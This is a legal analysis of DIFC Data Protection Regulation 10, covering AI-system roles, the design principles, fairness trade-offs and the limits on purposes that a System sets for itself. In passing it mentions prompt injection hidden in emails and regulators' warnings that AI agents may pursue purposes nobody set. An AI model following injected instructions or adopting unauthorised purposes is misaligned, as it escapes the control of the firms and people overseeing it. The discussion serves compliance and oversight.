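# The design principles in DIFC Regulation 10: ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable AI systems

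## What Regulation 10 is and whom it binds

Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) Data Protection Regulations governs artificial intelligence (AI). Since 1 September 2023 it has applied to AI systems that can process personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. These systems must be ethical, fair, transparent, secure and accountable by design, and they may process personal data only for purposes that people define, approve or limit. The law firm Clyde & Co noted in *DIFC enacts landmark regulation for autonomous and semi-autonomous systems* (2023) that the provisions were among the first in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) to mention AI.

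### The DIFC, the Law and the Commissioner

The DIFC is a financial free zone in Dubai that dates from 2004 and adopted its first data protection law that year. UAE federal civil and commercial law does not apply there, and the zone makes its own, according to DataGuidance's *Dubai International Financial Centre*. In the zone, 52% of firms use AI, up from 33% in 2024, according to ANI's *DFSA Advances Competitiveness with AI and New Regulations* (2026).

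The current statute is DIFC Law No. 5 of 2020 (the Law), in force since 1 July 2020. Its March 2022 consolidation, DIFC's *Data Protection Law* (2022), divides responsibility between two roles. A Controller determines the purposes and means of processing data, and a Processor handles the data on a Controller's behalf. The individual the data relates to is the Data Subject.

The Commissioner of Data Protection (the Commissioner) supervises and enforces the Law. The Commissioner can audit firms, investigate complaints, order a firm to stop processing, fine it and take it to the DIFC Court. The Commissioner must act independently and take instructions from no one. DIFC's web page *Commissioner of Data Protection* names Jacques Visser as Commissioner. Visser is also Chief Legal Officer of the DIFC Authority, which consults the public on new rules, and was the named recipient for comments on Regulation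 10 in both 2023 and 2026.

Regulations sit one level below the Law. The board of the DIFC Authority makes them after consulting the Commissioner, normally with at least 30 days for public comment, and they are binding. Guidance is only "indicative and non-binding". That difference matters a good deal here, because the official text, DIFC's *Data Protection Regulations* (2023), has twelve footnotes of guidance to Regulation 10, and some of what the drafters intended appears nowhere else. (Regulation 10 begins on page 9 of that text. AGORA's *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* is a convenient online copy, but an unofficial one with a machine-generated summary.)

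### Why a data protection rule became the rule for AI

The DIFC Authority gave its reasons in an April 2023 consultation paper, *Amended Data Protection Regulations* (2023). It wrote that AI systems use exponentially more personal data than any earlier technology. It was also concerned about generative AI, which learns from instructions and patterns how to process data. The Authority thought this could improve people's quality of life, but could also produce unwanted bias or lead to actions that harm the individual.

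The DIFC Authority argued that such systems were "still a vastly unknown quantity", but that controls could still be put on their processing of personal data. A regulator who cannot predict what a model will do can still require a firm to tell people about it, to have a lawful basis for using their data, and to bring in a human at certain points. Other jurisdictions were drafting principles and frameworks, and some were regulating the content and composition of algorithms. The Authority chose instead to take "a small but important first step", mostly by stressing the duties that Controllers and Processors already had under the Law. It suggested that use cases and case studies should accompany the rule as guidance, and that further regulation could develop from there.

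Adding a regulation to the existing Law had clear practical advantages. The Law already listed the protection of personal data in emerging technologies among its purposes, the Commissioner already had powers to inspect and fine, and the Authority's board could add the regulation without asking the Ruler of Dubai for a new law. But some of the controls depend on understanding the system. Regulation 10 requires processing to be explainable in non-technical terms, which is hard to achieve for a model whose workings are poorly understood. A rule about personal data also only addresses harms that involve personal data.

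The Authority seems to have known that this was provisional. It put "regulating" in quotation marks and asked respondents whether data protection principles were a reasonable starting point, what other approaches they would suggest, and whether an international body should agree a common set of principles.

### What counts as a System

The scope of Regulation 10 depends on the term "System", which Regulation 10.1.1 defines as "any machine-based system operating in an autonomous or semi-autonomous manner" that can process personal data and generate output from that processing. The purposes of the processing can come from people, from the System itself, or from both. The drafters adapted the definition from guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and from a draft of the EU's AI Act.

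Autonomy separates a System from ordinary software. In a guidance note, DIFC excludes "purely automated systems", which have no autonomy and which humans control deterministically, because the Law already has provisions on automated processing. A lender's scorecard that assigns fixed points for income and years in the same job would presumably be excluded. A model that learned its weights from past loans is probably a System. But the boundary isn't sharp, since a trained model may also return the same score for the same applicant every time, and neither the definition nor the note contains a test for how much autonomy is enough.

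The second limit is personal data. A machine that cannot process personal data is not a System, and the prohibitions in Regulation 10.3 concern only the processing of personal data. A program that forecasts oil prices from market data is therefore outside Regulation 10. The Law's definition of processing also excludes what a private person does for purely personal or household reasons and what law enforcement authorities do to prevent or prosecute crime.

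A footnote in the first guidance note, which is not binding, extends the Law surprisingly far. Under it, any use of a System that resembles the appearance or behaviour of an identifiable person counts as processing that person's data, even if the resemblance is unintentional and the System otherwise handles no personal data. On this reading, the owner of a synthetic presenter that happens to look like a real banker would come within the Law.

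### Deployers, Operators and Providers

Data protection law normally assigns responsibility to whoever decides why and how to process the data. With a System that sets some of its own purposes, there may be no such person. DIFC gives this as the reason for introducing new roles, which it adapted partly from the draft AI Act and partly from draft Chinese rules on generative AI. Regulation 10.1.1 defines them as follows:

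- A Deployer is the person under whose authority, on whose direction or for whose benefit a System runs, or who receives the benefit of its operation or output. It makes no difference whether the Deployer hosts the System or sets any of its purposes.
- A Provider develops a System, or commissions one, in order to make it available to Operators or Deployers.
- An Operator is a Provider that also runs or supervises the System for a Deployer and on the Deployer's direction, whether or not it has any control over the processing.

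When a bank in the DIFC scores loan applicants with a vendor's credit model, the bank is the Deployer because the model runs for its benefit, and the applicants are the Data Subjects. The vendor is a Provider because it built the model to sell it. If the vendor also runs the model for the bank on its own servers, it is an Operator too. If the bank installs the model and runs it alone, there is no Operator.

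Regulation 10.3.4 then treats a Deployer as a Controller and an Operator as a Processor under the Law. The guidance compares a System to an employee, because a firm answers for what its staff do with personal data and should answer for its System in the same way. Most of the legal risk in the example therefore falls on the bank. Under Article 64 of the Law, a Controller is liable for the damage that unlawful processing causes, while a Processor is liable only if it breaches duties specific to Processors or departs from the Controller's lawful instructions.

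The definitions fit the central case well but give odd results in less typical ones. The word "benefit" makes the definition of Deployer very wide. It covers a sister company that receives the bank's credit scores and, read literally, the applicant who gets a loan, though the exclusion for personal activity presumably exempts the applicant. The definition of Operator is narrower than one would expect. A managed-service company that runs a model it neither developed nor commissioned is not a Provider, so it can't be an Operator, although it may well be a Processor under the ordinary rules.

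The bigger gap is for vendors who only sell Systems. Regulation 10.3.2 forbids any "person" to provide or offer a System that falls short, which plainly covers them. But under Articles 59, 61 and 62 of the Law, in the 2022 consolidation, only a Controller or a Processor can commit a contravention, receive a direction from the Commissioner or incur a fine, and a pure Provider is neither. The right to sue that the DIFC added in July 2025 is likewise a right against Controllers and Processors, according to DLA Piper's *Updates to the DIFC Protection Laws* (2025). The Regulations also bind only those whom the Law binds. Since the 2025 amendments, these are Controllers and Processors incorporated in the DIFC, wherever they process data, and others for processing inside the zone, according to Baker McKenzie's *United Arab Emirates* (2025). The Commissioner therefore probably cannot act against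 a foreign developer that supplies a model to the bank but never handles the applicants' data.

The drafters appear to have expected this. Their guidance describes Deployers and Operators as the visible parties who must answer for compliance, and who will therefore buy only from developers that can assure them by contract that the System complies by design. So the bank's contract with its vendor has to include many of the obligations that the regulation does not impose on the vendor directly.

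### How the provisions fit together

Regulation 10.3.1 lists the five design principles, which the text calls "concepts". It applies to Systems in products, services or other uses that may affect a Data Subject, "negatively or positively". It requires a System to meet the principles but does not itself specify who is responsible for ensuring this.

Under Regulation 10.3.2, no person may use, operate, provide or offer a System to process personal data, or receive the benefit of its output, unless the System meets three conditions. It must respect the limit on purposes, its design must comply with Regulation 10.3.1, and it must satisfy any audit and certification requirements that the Commissioner sets. The design principles therefore bind those who use a System. The bank in the example may not use the vendor's model if the model treats applicants unfairly by design, even though the bank wrote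 none of the code.

The scope of the prohibition in Regulation 10.3.2 is unclear because "for commercial use" could qualify every verb in "use, operate, provide, offer or otherwise make available for commercial use", or only "make available". If it qualifies every verb, the rule covers only commercial use and might not apply to a charity, a public body or perhaps a firm's internal staffing tool. If it qualifies only "make available", any use of a non-compliant System to process personal data breaks the rule, and the phrase exempts only people who release a System for non-commercial purposes such as research.

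The second reading seems somewhat better. The first produces the clumsy "use for commercial use", and the ban on receiving a System's benefit or output has no commercial qualifier. The Law also already exempts private and household activity, so the qualifier isn't needed to protect individuals. But readers often take a phrase at the end of a list to govern the whole list, and none of the guidance notes explains the phrase here. Both readings give the same answer for the bank scoring customers, but they may not for an employer that screens its own staff.

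### High Risk Processing Activities

Regulation 10.3.3 adds stricter conditions for some high-risk processing. The Commissioner must first have established audit and certification requirements for it, and the firm must appoint an Autonomous Systems Officer (ASO) to oversee the System. The Law defines High Risk Processing Activities under four sub-clauses, any one of which is enough:

- (a) the adoption of new or different technologies or methods that materially increase the risk to Data Subjects' security or rights, or make those rights harder to exercise;
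- (b) the processing of a considerable amount of personal data, where a high risk to the Data Subject is likely;
- (c) systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- (d) the processing of a material amount of special categories of data, such as data on health, religion or ethnic origin.

Regulation 10.3.3 refers only to sub-clause (a). The law firm Clifford Chance, in *DIFC Data Protection Law* (2020), had already suggested AI and machine learning as examples of that sub-clause, so many Systems could fall under it. But new technology is not enough by itself. It must also materially increase the risk or make data subjects' rights harder to exercise. This is a little strange for credit scoring, which belongs most naturally under (c). The bank's model comes under the stricter regime only if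 it also meets (a), and a lender could argue that a kind of model in use for years is no longer new. The guidance note to Regulation 10.3.3 covers high-risk processing in general and doesn't mention the restriction to (a), but the regulation is the binding text and should prevail where the two conflict.

### Dates and current status

The consultation on the original rule closed on 17 May 2023. The DIFC announced the enactment on 7 September, six days after the rule took effect.

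A second consultation, on Consultation Paper No. 3 of 2026, ran from 18 June to 18 July 2026 (Gulf News, *Proposed changes focus on AI systems, certification and data governance*, 2026). The proposals would add safety as a sixth design principle, add detail on the ASO, and let the Commissioner recognise external certification schemes. According to the law firm Hadef & Partners, they would not change how responsibility is divided between Deployers and Operators (*AI and Data Privacy Proposed Changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations*, 2026).

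There was no sign by November 2026 that the proposed amendments had been enacted. LexisNexis noted in *DIFC consultation amended data protection regulations* (2026) that, when the consultation opened, the Regulations had not changed since 2023, so the text of 1 September 2023, Consolidated Version No. 2, still appears to be the law. Firms would be unwise to treat the proposed 2026 wording as settled, because DLA Piper found that the DIFC's July 2025 amendments to the Law left out several changes from that February's consultation paper.

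## The five design principles and the proposed sixth

The design principles apply wherever a System may affect a Data Subject. A possible effect is enough, even a beneficial one, so the principles cover a lender's model that only ever offers discounts. A model that uses card transactions only to forecast how much cash each branch needs might be exempt, because its output changes nothing for any individual customer, but a leak of the transactions could still hurt people. Few Systems are therefore likely to be exempt. In January 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown restated the five principles as current in *AI Regulation in the DIFC*.

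How strictly the principles bind is less clear, because the drafters changed verbs partway through. Regulation 10.3.1 opens by saying that a System "must be designed in accordance with the following concepts". The clauses on ethics and fairness then use "should", while those on transparency, security and accountability use "must". Despite the "should", ethics and fairness seem to be requirements rather than aspirations, because the opening "must" governs the whole list, Regulation 10.3.2(b) prohibits a System that does not comply with it, and DIFC's guidance calls all five principles "overarching requirements". The "should" more plausibly gives firms some leeway on results. A firm has to design against bias, but some bias in the output may not by itself put the firm in breach.

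### Ethical

Under Regulation 10.3.1(a), a System's "algorithmic decisions and the associated data lineage" should be "unbiased and mitigated". Data lineage is the record of where data came from and how it changed on its way into the System. The clause also states that the principle is closely linked with fairness and transparency, but it does not mention manipulation, exploitation or human dignity.

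The clause is therefore much narrower than its name suggests. Suppose a bank's marketing model learns which customers gamble and offers them expensive credit late at night. If it treats gamblers of every race and gender alike, and the bank's records are sound, the model satisfies the words of the clause. The words after the colon are the only content the drafters gave "ethical", and the guidance mentions "ethical compliance" without expanding on it. This weakens the argument that "ethical" has its ordinary wide meaning and that those words only illustrate it. The Law covers some of what the clause omits, since it separately requires firms to process personal data fairly and for legitimate purposes.

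The fairness clause concerns how a System treats people, while the ethical clause also covers skew in the records the System learns from. For example, a bank that for years refused most applicants from one district has no repayment records for the people it refused. A model trained on the bank's records has data on that district only from the few unusual customers who got a loan.

The word "mitigated" is a poor fit because people mitigate a bias or a risk, not a decision. The drafters presumably meant that firms should mitigate whatever bias remains. The bank might know about the missing district and correct for it, say by giving more weight to the few repayment records it has. It would then comply if mitigation is enough, but not if the lineage itself has to be unbiased, because its past refusals would still be in the record. The lenient reading is more workable, since nearly every lender's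 records reflect its old lending policies, but the text joins "unbiased" and "mitigated" with "and" rather than "or".

### Fair

Under Regulation 10.3.1(b), systems should treat everyone "equally and fairly, regardless of race, gender, or other specifically subjective factors". Their design should also keep bias out or, where possible, reduce any bias that could lead to "unfair outcomes".

The fairness clause goes well beyond the Law. Article 9 requires fair processing but doesn't explain it, and the article headed "Non-discrimination" only stops a Controller from penalising people who exercise their data protection rights. A bank that scored women lower than men would not breach that article, but it would be at serious risk of breaching the fairness clause.

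Neither the Law nor the Regulations defines "specifically subjective factors", and the phrase is odd because race and gender are not subjective in any usual sense. DIFC's web page on the Commissioner describes special category data as "subjective or inherent to the person". If the drafters meant the same thing, the phrase would cover the Law's special categories, which include religion, political opinions, health and trade-union membership.

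The match is imperfect, though. Gender is in the fairness clause but is not a special category. Criminal record is a special category, but it would be strange if a fraud-screening System had to ignore past fraud convictions. Age and nationality appear in neither list, so a bank that scores applicants partly by nationality can't tell from the text whether it has broken the rule. The web page is also a general introduction, not guidance on Regulation 10, so it carries little weight.

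It is also unclear whether "regardless of" means that a System must not see a person's race or gender at all. Removing the data does not remove the bias, because a district or a first name can stand in for it, and a firm that holds no data on race will struggle to detect the problem. Under Article 11(k) of the Law, in DIFC's 2022 consolidation, a firm may process special category data where this is proportional and necessary to protect someone from potential bias. The article adds an obscure condition that the risk would increase whether or not the firm processes such data. It would make little sense for the Regulations to prohibit a check for bias that the Law permits, so "regardless of" probably concerns how the System treats people, not what its developers may measure.

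Equal treatment has several meanings, and a System usually cannot satisfy all of them. For example, suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in Group A would repay, and 30 of 100 in Group B would. In both groups, a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Repayers approved | 48 (80%) | 24 (80%) |
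| Non-repayers approved | 8 (20%) | 14 (20%) |
| Total approved | 56 | 38 |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 86% | 63% |

The model is perfectly fair by one measure, because an applicant's group does not affect the chance of a loan, either among those who would repay or among those who would default. But Group A gets 56 loans and Group B gets 38. Approval is also a less reliable sign of repayment in Group B, where more than a third of the borrowers will default.

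The bank can fix either gap, but doing so widens the other. To make approvals equally reliable while still approving 80% of repayers, it would have to cut the non-repayers it approves in Group B from 14 to 4, so that 24 of 28 borrowers repay. Non-repayers would then have a 20% chance of approval in Group A and about 6% in Group B, and Group B would get half as many loans as Group A. To equalise approvals at 56, the bank would have to approve 18 more people in Group B. Only 6 of the people it had rejected there would repay, so even if it approved all 6, only 54% of its Group B borrowers would repay.

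Better engineering would narrow these gaps, but it would not remove them while the model still makes mistakes. Let $p$ be the share of a group that would repay, $t$ the share of repayers the model approves, and $f$ the share of non-repayers it approves. The share of approved applicants who repay is then

$$\frac{tp}{tp + f(1-p)}$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both groups and neither is zero, this share is higher in the group with the higher $p$. The approval rate, $tp + f(1-p)$, also differs between the groups unless $t = f$, which means the model doesn't distinguish repayers from non-repayers.

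Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a more general result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. First, a score should mean the same thing in each group, so that about 70% of the people in each group with a score of 70% repay. Second, the average score of people who repay should be the same in each group. Third, the average score of people who don't repay should also be the same in each group. All three can hold only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same overall repayment rate.

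The Regulation does not specify which of these measures to use. "Treat all individuals equally" fits equal error rates fairly well, since it focuses on individuals and how the System handles them. "Unfair outcomes" could refer to approval rates, especially if Group B repays less often because of past discrimination in employment. A lender would probably stress reliability, and could add that a loan doesn't help a borrower who can't repay it. Each position is defensible on the text. The bank still has to choose, because under Regulation 10.2.2(d) it is expected to have an algorithm that calls in a human when processing may have an unfair impact, and that algorithm needs a working definition of "unfair".

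The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it has to estimate its error rates instead of calculating them directly from its own records. The estimate depends on the same data lineage that the ethical clause covers.

### Transparent

Regulation 10.3.1(c) requires a System's processing of personal data to be "explainable" to Data Subjects and "other stakeholders" in non-technical terms, with appropriate evidence to support the explanation. The ethical and fairness clauses don't require this, so a model could satisfy them by treating everyone equally even if the people it scores can't understand how it works. The clause doesn't identify the "other stakeholders", but auditors and the Commissioner are obvious candidates.

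The main uncertainty is whether a firm must be able to explain the processing in general or each decision. For a lending model, a general explanation might be that it uses income, debts and payment history to estimate the chance of repayment. An explanation of one decision would be that the applicant was refused mainly because of two missed card payments in March. A general explanation is much easier to give, particularly for a complex model.

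The view that a general explanation is enough has decent support. The clause refers to "Processing" and doesn't mention decisions. The Law's nearest equivalent, Article 29, requires "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and a firm gives that information when it collects the data, before it has decided anything. DIFC's guidance on the related duty to notify users is also forward-looking, since it aims to let people assess the risks and decide whether to object or withdraw the legal basis for the processing.

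On the other hand, the Law defines processing broadly enough to cover the scoring of a single applicant. Regulation 10.3.5 also lets Data Subjects challenge the "outcome" of processing by a System, which is hard to do without knowing the reasons for it. Under Article 38 of the Law, people can often demand a manual review of a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has serious consequences for them. If the reviewer can't find out why the model refused someone, they can only make the decision again from scratch.

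On balance, a firm that makes consequential decisions about people should expect to explain individual ones, although the text does not require it. The demand for evidence makes this harder. A language model that assesses applications can give a fluent reason for a refusal, but that reason may not have influenced the result. It is a non-technical explanation of a sort, but it is hard to see how it could have "appropriate supporting evidence" unless the firm has tested whether changing the stated factor changes the decision.

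The clause also says "explainable" rather than "explained", so it requires the firm to be able to give an explanation. The duties to give one come from other provisions.

### Secure

Under Regulation 10.3.1(d), a System must keep personal data protected and confidential. It must also "prevent data breaches" that could cause reputational, psychological, financial, professional or other harm.

The Law already has a security duty, but a different one. Article 9 requires "appropriate technical or organisational measures", and Article 14 requires a level of security appropriate to the risks, taking into account good industry practice. These are duties to take suitable care. The clause in Regulation 10 describes a result and contains no "appropriate" or "reasonable". (The Law's July 2025 amendments dealt with remedies, territorial scope and data sharing, among other things, according to Dubai Media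 Office's *DIFC announces enactment of amendments to select DIFC legislation* (2025), and probably left the security duty alone.)

The difference matters when a careful firm suffers a breach. Suppose a bank encrypts its data, installs every update and tests its defences, and an attacker then gets in through a flaw nobody knew about. The bank has probably complied with the Law, but on a literal reading of Regulation 10, its System falls short because it failed to prevent a breach.

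Clyde & Co read the security clause as a duty to design Systems to prevent breaches, which seems better than the literal reading. The opening of Regulation 10.3.1 concerns how a System is designed. No one can guarantee that a System will never leak, so the literal reading would also make almost every System unlawful to use. It does have some support, since the drafters could have used the Law's softer formula and didn't, and the Commissioner called the approach "outcomes-based" in 2023, as Gokulan reported in *Dubai's DIFC tightens data protection for AI networks*. But regulators often use that phrase to mean that they set the goal and let firms choose the method, which falls well short of liability for every failure.

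Even on the milder reading, the clause adds something to the Law, because it applies to the System itself as well as to the firm's defences around it. A chatbot may reveal one customer's details to another because it memorised them in training, or because someone used a cleverly worded prompt. This is plainly a failure to keep the data confidential, though it is debatable whether it is a "breach of security", which is how the Law defines a Personal Data Breach.

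### Accountable

Regulation 10.3.1(e) requires mechanisms to ensure "responsibility and accountability for enabling its Systems and outcomes". "Its" presumably refers to the firm, although grammatically it refers to a System. The mechanisms "may include" internal governance and controls for regular monitoring, or regular audits by an outside organisation, so that someone can assess the algorithms, data and design processes.

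This clause concerns the people around the System, while the other clauses describe qualities of the System or its data. It also extends to "outcomes", which means monitoring the System after launch. A credit model may be accurate when the bank installs it but become much less accurate after a recession. Its results may then be unfair even though its design was fair, and no one will notice unless someone checks them.

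"May include" leaves the minimum unclear. The list only gives examples, and joins them with "or", so a firm doesn't have to commission an external audit. It is less clear whether a firm could do neither of the listed examples. A small fund manager might, for instance, name one director as responsible for its client-screening model and have that director sign a form each year. This is arguably a mechanism, because somebody is responsible, but it's hard to call it accountability for outcomes when the director has no means of finding out whether the model works. Article 14 of the Law suggests a sensible middle position, because it scales a firm's compliance programme to its resources, the data it handles and the risks to individuals. Under that approach, simple periodic checks could be enough for the fund manager but not for a large bank.

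The clause is hard to apply to vendors. A developer can build logs and monitoring tools into a product, but it can't set up the customer's risk committee. If accountability depends on the customer's governance, no product fully complies before it is sold, yet Regulation 10.3.2 forbids anyone to offer a non-compliant System. A workable reading would require the vendor to make oversight possible and the Deployer to carry it out.

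### Safe: the 2026 proposal

The June 2026 proposals would add "safety" to the list in Regulation 10.3.1. According to the summary by Hadef & Partners (2026), firms would have to design and operate Systems with safeguards to identify how the System uses data, assess the risks of harm (including physical harm), and reduce the chance of discriminatory or biased results.

The existing principles mostly cover two of these aims. Identifying data use overlaps with transparency, and the ethical and fairness clauses already address bias. The DIFC's press release, published in Mid-East.Info's *DIFC Announces Consultation of amended DIFC Data Protection Regulations* (2026), describes the change as "enhancing requirements to embed safety", which suggests that the existing rules already required some safety.

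The proposed sixth principle mainly adds an assessment of harm. The existing five mention harm only as the consequence of a data breach. A robot that recognises customers' faces in a bank lobby and guides them to a desk could knock someone over and still be unbiased, explainable, secure and closely monitored. The five principles don't clearly require the bank to consider the risk of such a collision, but the proposed one would.

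The proposal gives physical harm only as an example, so the principle could cover other kinds. The model that offers late-night credit to gamblers passes the current ethical clause because it isn't biased. A duty to assess the risk of harm would at least make the bank write down what the model might do to those customers. The safety principle might therefore cover some of what the word "ethical" seemed to promise. The Law already requires an impact assessment before High Risk Processing Activities, but that assessment focuses on data protection and people's rights, and many Systems don't need one.

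It is unclear how much the bank would then have to do. As Hadef & Partners summarise it, the proposal refers to "reducing" bias but only "assessing" harm. A bank that carefully recorded the risk of collision and left the robot unchanged could argue on a technicality that it had complied. The argument is weak, because recording a risk does little to safeguard anyone from it, and the final wording could easily rule it out.

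The proposals would also insert "physical" into the security clause, apparently in its list of harms. This is a small change, because it would cover only bodily harm that results from a breach, such as when a stalker finds a home address that a System has leaked. The existing words "or other types of harm" arguably cover that case already, although a firm could argue that they extend only to harms similar to the four on the list, none of which is bodily. The lobby robot's collision involves no breach, so it would come under safety rather than security. If the robot hit someone because an intruder had taken control of it and its customer data, both clauses could apply.

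Hadef & Partners see the addition of safety as part of a wider shift towards AI with a physical form. They cite proposed guidance under which a System in a physical device would have to give its privacy notice through a common means of interaction, such as a voice assistant. Like the rest of Regulation 10, the safety principle would cover only systems that process personal data. A warehouse robot that steers around people without processing any personal data would not be covered, however dangerous it was.

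## The limit to purposes that people define or approve

A System could meet all five design principles and still be unlawful, because Regulation 10.3.2(a) separately limits the purposes for which it can process personal data. A purpose can qualify in three ways:

- People define it. For example, a bank tells a System to check card payments for fraud.
- People approve it. The System finds that the same payments also predict missed loan repayments and proposes to warn the lending team, and a manager agrees.
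- The System defines it, but only on the basis of principles and within constraints that people have defined. The bank lets the System take on new purposes that protect customers from financial crime, as long as it uses only payment data and never blocks an account. The System then starts looking for elderly customers who may be sending money to fraudsters, although nobody told it to.

A purpose that the System defines for itself needs both principles and constraints. A principle, such as "act in customers' interests", gives the System a basis for adopting a purpose, and a constraint, such as "never sell the data", rules some purposes out. But Regulation 10 sets no minimum level of detail, so a firm could adopt "improve the customer experience" as its principle, which would exclude very little.

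These limits are part of the prohibition, not the definition of a System. Mayer Brown describes a System as one that processes data for human-defined purposes or for purposes it defines "within human-set parameters", but the definition in Regulation 10.1.1 contains no such parameters. If it did, a machine with no limits on its purposes would not be a System, and the prohibition would not apply to it.

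Regulation 10.3.3 covers high-risk processing, where new technology materially increases the risk to individuals. Under Regulation 10.3.3(c), a System may do this processing "solely for human-defined or human-approved purposes". The System can still propose a purpose, but a person has to approve it before the System acts on it.

### Purpose limitation and human oversight

The purpose limit in Regulation 10.3.2(a) concerns who set the purpose. It is easy to confuse with the ordinary purpose limitation in Article 9 of the Law, which concerns what a firm uses the data for. The law firm Linklaters' *Data Protected* summarises Article 9 as requiring firms to collect personal data for specific, explicit and legitimate purposes, and not to process it in a way that is incompatible with them.

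A System can pass either test and fail the other. If a bank manager tells a System to search customers' donations and build a political mailing list, a person has defined the purpose, but the bank has almost certainly breached Article 9. A System with no human limits on its purposes might start warning customers about duplicate payments. That is probably compatible with running their accounts, but nobody defined, approved or limited the purpose.

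Regulation 10.2.1 requires Deployers and Operators to follow Article 9 as well, which limits the use of purposes that a System defines for itself. The firm must have specific purposes when it collects the data, and a purpose that the System sets later can't be one of them. Even if the new purpose fits the firm's principles and constraints, it will generally have to be compatible with the original purposes.

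Human oversight is a separate matter, because it concerns whether a person can step in. A System that blocks suspicious cards at 3 a.m. with nobody on duty has no oversight, even though people defined its purpose. An agent that picks its own goals lacks a human-defined purpose, but it is still under oversight if an analyst is watching and ready to stop it.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes four levels of autonomy. The agent may propose while a person acts, the two may collaborate, the agent may act after consulting a person or getting approval, or it may act while a person observes. These levels describe who carries out the work, so a firm could choose any of them without deciding who sets the purposes.

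### What a System is "capable of"

Under Regulation 10.3.2(a), a System must be "capable of" processing personal data only for permitted purposes. This requirement concerns what the System could do, so a firm could fail to meet it without misusing anyone's data.

On a strict reading, every general-purpose model might fail the test. An assistant that a bank uses to draft letters could also guess customers' religion or rank employees by how likely they are to resign, and the bank has defined neither purpose. Arguably, though, the assistant would do these things only if a user asked, and a user's prompt is itself a human-defined purpose. Clyde & Co take "human-defined" to mean determined by human involvement, which a prompt would satisfy.

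The reply is good, but it makes the purpose limit rather weak, because the text does not specify which human must define or approve the purpose. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that a System reads (prompt injection). The attacker is a person, so the purpose is literally human-defined. A court might read "human" as someone with authority over the System, but the clause doesn't include that restriction. The security principle covers such attacks more directly.

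The reply is also less convincing for AI agents, which use language models, databases and other tools to pursue a goal over many steps. The AEPD notes that agents can start actions on their own initiative, although their goals and rules come from developers, the team that deploys them and users. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of a January 2026 report on agents by the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns that an agent may misinterpret its instructions or do something unexpected. An agent that misreads an instruction may pursue a purpose that nobody set. If this possibility alone broke the rule, probably no agent that handles personal data would be lawful, and the permission for self-defined purposes would be nearly useless.

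It seems better to apply the test to the System as the firm has configured it, with its tools, permissions and data, because the regulation governs a "System" and not the underlying model. The ICO also found that an agent's design and architecture affect how data protection law applies. A firm can limit an agent to certain records or require it to ask before opening others. The AEPD suggests lists of permitted services for each processing activity, and circuit breakers that halt an agent when it departs from its target.

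Even on this reading, the word "capable" matters, because a staff policy against profiling customers' family lives would not be enough if the agent could still open the relevant records and profile them.

Regulation 10.3.3(c), the high-risk rule, covers the purposes for which a System "Processes" data and has no test of what the System could do. It is stricter than Regulation 10.3.2 about purposes but looser about capability. Regulation 10.3.2 presumably applies to high-risk Systems as well, so they would have to satisfy both. A firm could then let an agent set some of its own purposes in low-risk work and use the same agent for high-risk work, provided the agent kept to approved purposes there.

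### Who approves, when and in what detail

Regulation 10 does not define "human-approved", but the text implies that approval has to come before the processing. If a manager approves a purpose only after the System has processed data for it, the System was capable of processing data for an unapproved purpose.

Approval also has to be fairly specific. If a manager could approve "any purpose that benefits clients" in advance, firms would not need principles and constraints, and the conditions on self-defined purposes would have no effect. An analyst who watches an agent and doesn't stop it probably hasn't approved its purposes either, because approval ordinarily involves a decision.

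The text does not specify who may approve a purpose, so a junior employee, a vendor's engineer or a customer who clicks "accept" could all qualify. The AEPD wrote its criteria for effective human supervision for people who review automated decisions, but they would also be a sensible guide for approving purposes. Under them, a supervisor needs authority to change the outcome, enough training to assess it, independence from pressure, and the time and information to do the job.

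A person can approve an agent's action without approving its purpose. The AEPD recommends that firms require human approval before an agent makes a payment, sends a communication or permanently deletes data. This safeguard is useful, but a manager can approve an email to a client without knowing why the agent chose that client.

### Purposes and intermediate steps

An agent breaks its goal into subtasks, and Regulation 10 does not distinguish a purpose from a step towards one. If only the overall goal counts as a purpose, nearly every purpose is human-defined, because a person nearly always sets the goal, and the rules on self-defined purposes would hardly ever apply. If every step counts, an agent that books business trips would need human authority to look in the traveller's diary, and again to give the traveller's name to each hotel, which would be unworkable for any firm.

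British and Spanish regulators have looked at a similar problem under their own laws. Their views do not bind the Commissioner, and Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the ICO's report is not formal guidance even in the UK. But DIFC describes the Law as consistent with EU and UK data protection rules, so the regulators' views are reasonable to consult.

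The ICO distinguishes two risks. An agent may pursue a human-set objective in a way that the people concerned would not reasonably expect, or it may use information for a purpose other than the one the firm collected it for. The AEPD accepts that using an agent can add purposes to a processing activity. It wants firms to ensure that every subtask is necessary and to tell people about a new purpose before starting any further processing for it.

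Together these views suggest a workable test. A step belongs to the human-defined purpose if it is necessary for that purpose and the people concerned would reasonably expect it. Otherwise the firm should treat it as a separate purpose. This test is not in Regulation 10, but firms can check it against the record that Regulation 2 requires them to keep. That record must accurately describe their processing, including its purposes, although firms with fewer than 50 employees are exempt unless they do high-risk processing. If a careful firm would list the step there as a separate purpose, it probably is one.

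A firm might try to avoid the problem by defining its purpose so broadly that it covers every step. The ICO lists this among the new risks of open-ended agents. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026) advises firms to set a specific purpose for each processing activity instead. Purposes may also drift when one agent serves several activities, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*. The AEPD's remedy is to divide the agent's memory so that, for example, what it learns while handling complaints is not available when it sells loans.

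### The conflict with the notice rules

Regulation 10.2.2(a) requires firms to notify users about processing that people do not initiate, control or direct. Its examples of what the notice might cover include a System that can define further purposes by itself and one that "can otherwise Process Personal Data for purposes that are not human-defined". The last example appears to describe a System that Regulation 10.3.2(a) prohibits, and it would be odd to require a notice about a System that no one may use. The explanations below are interpretation, not official guidance.

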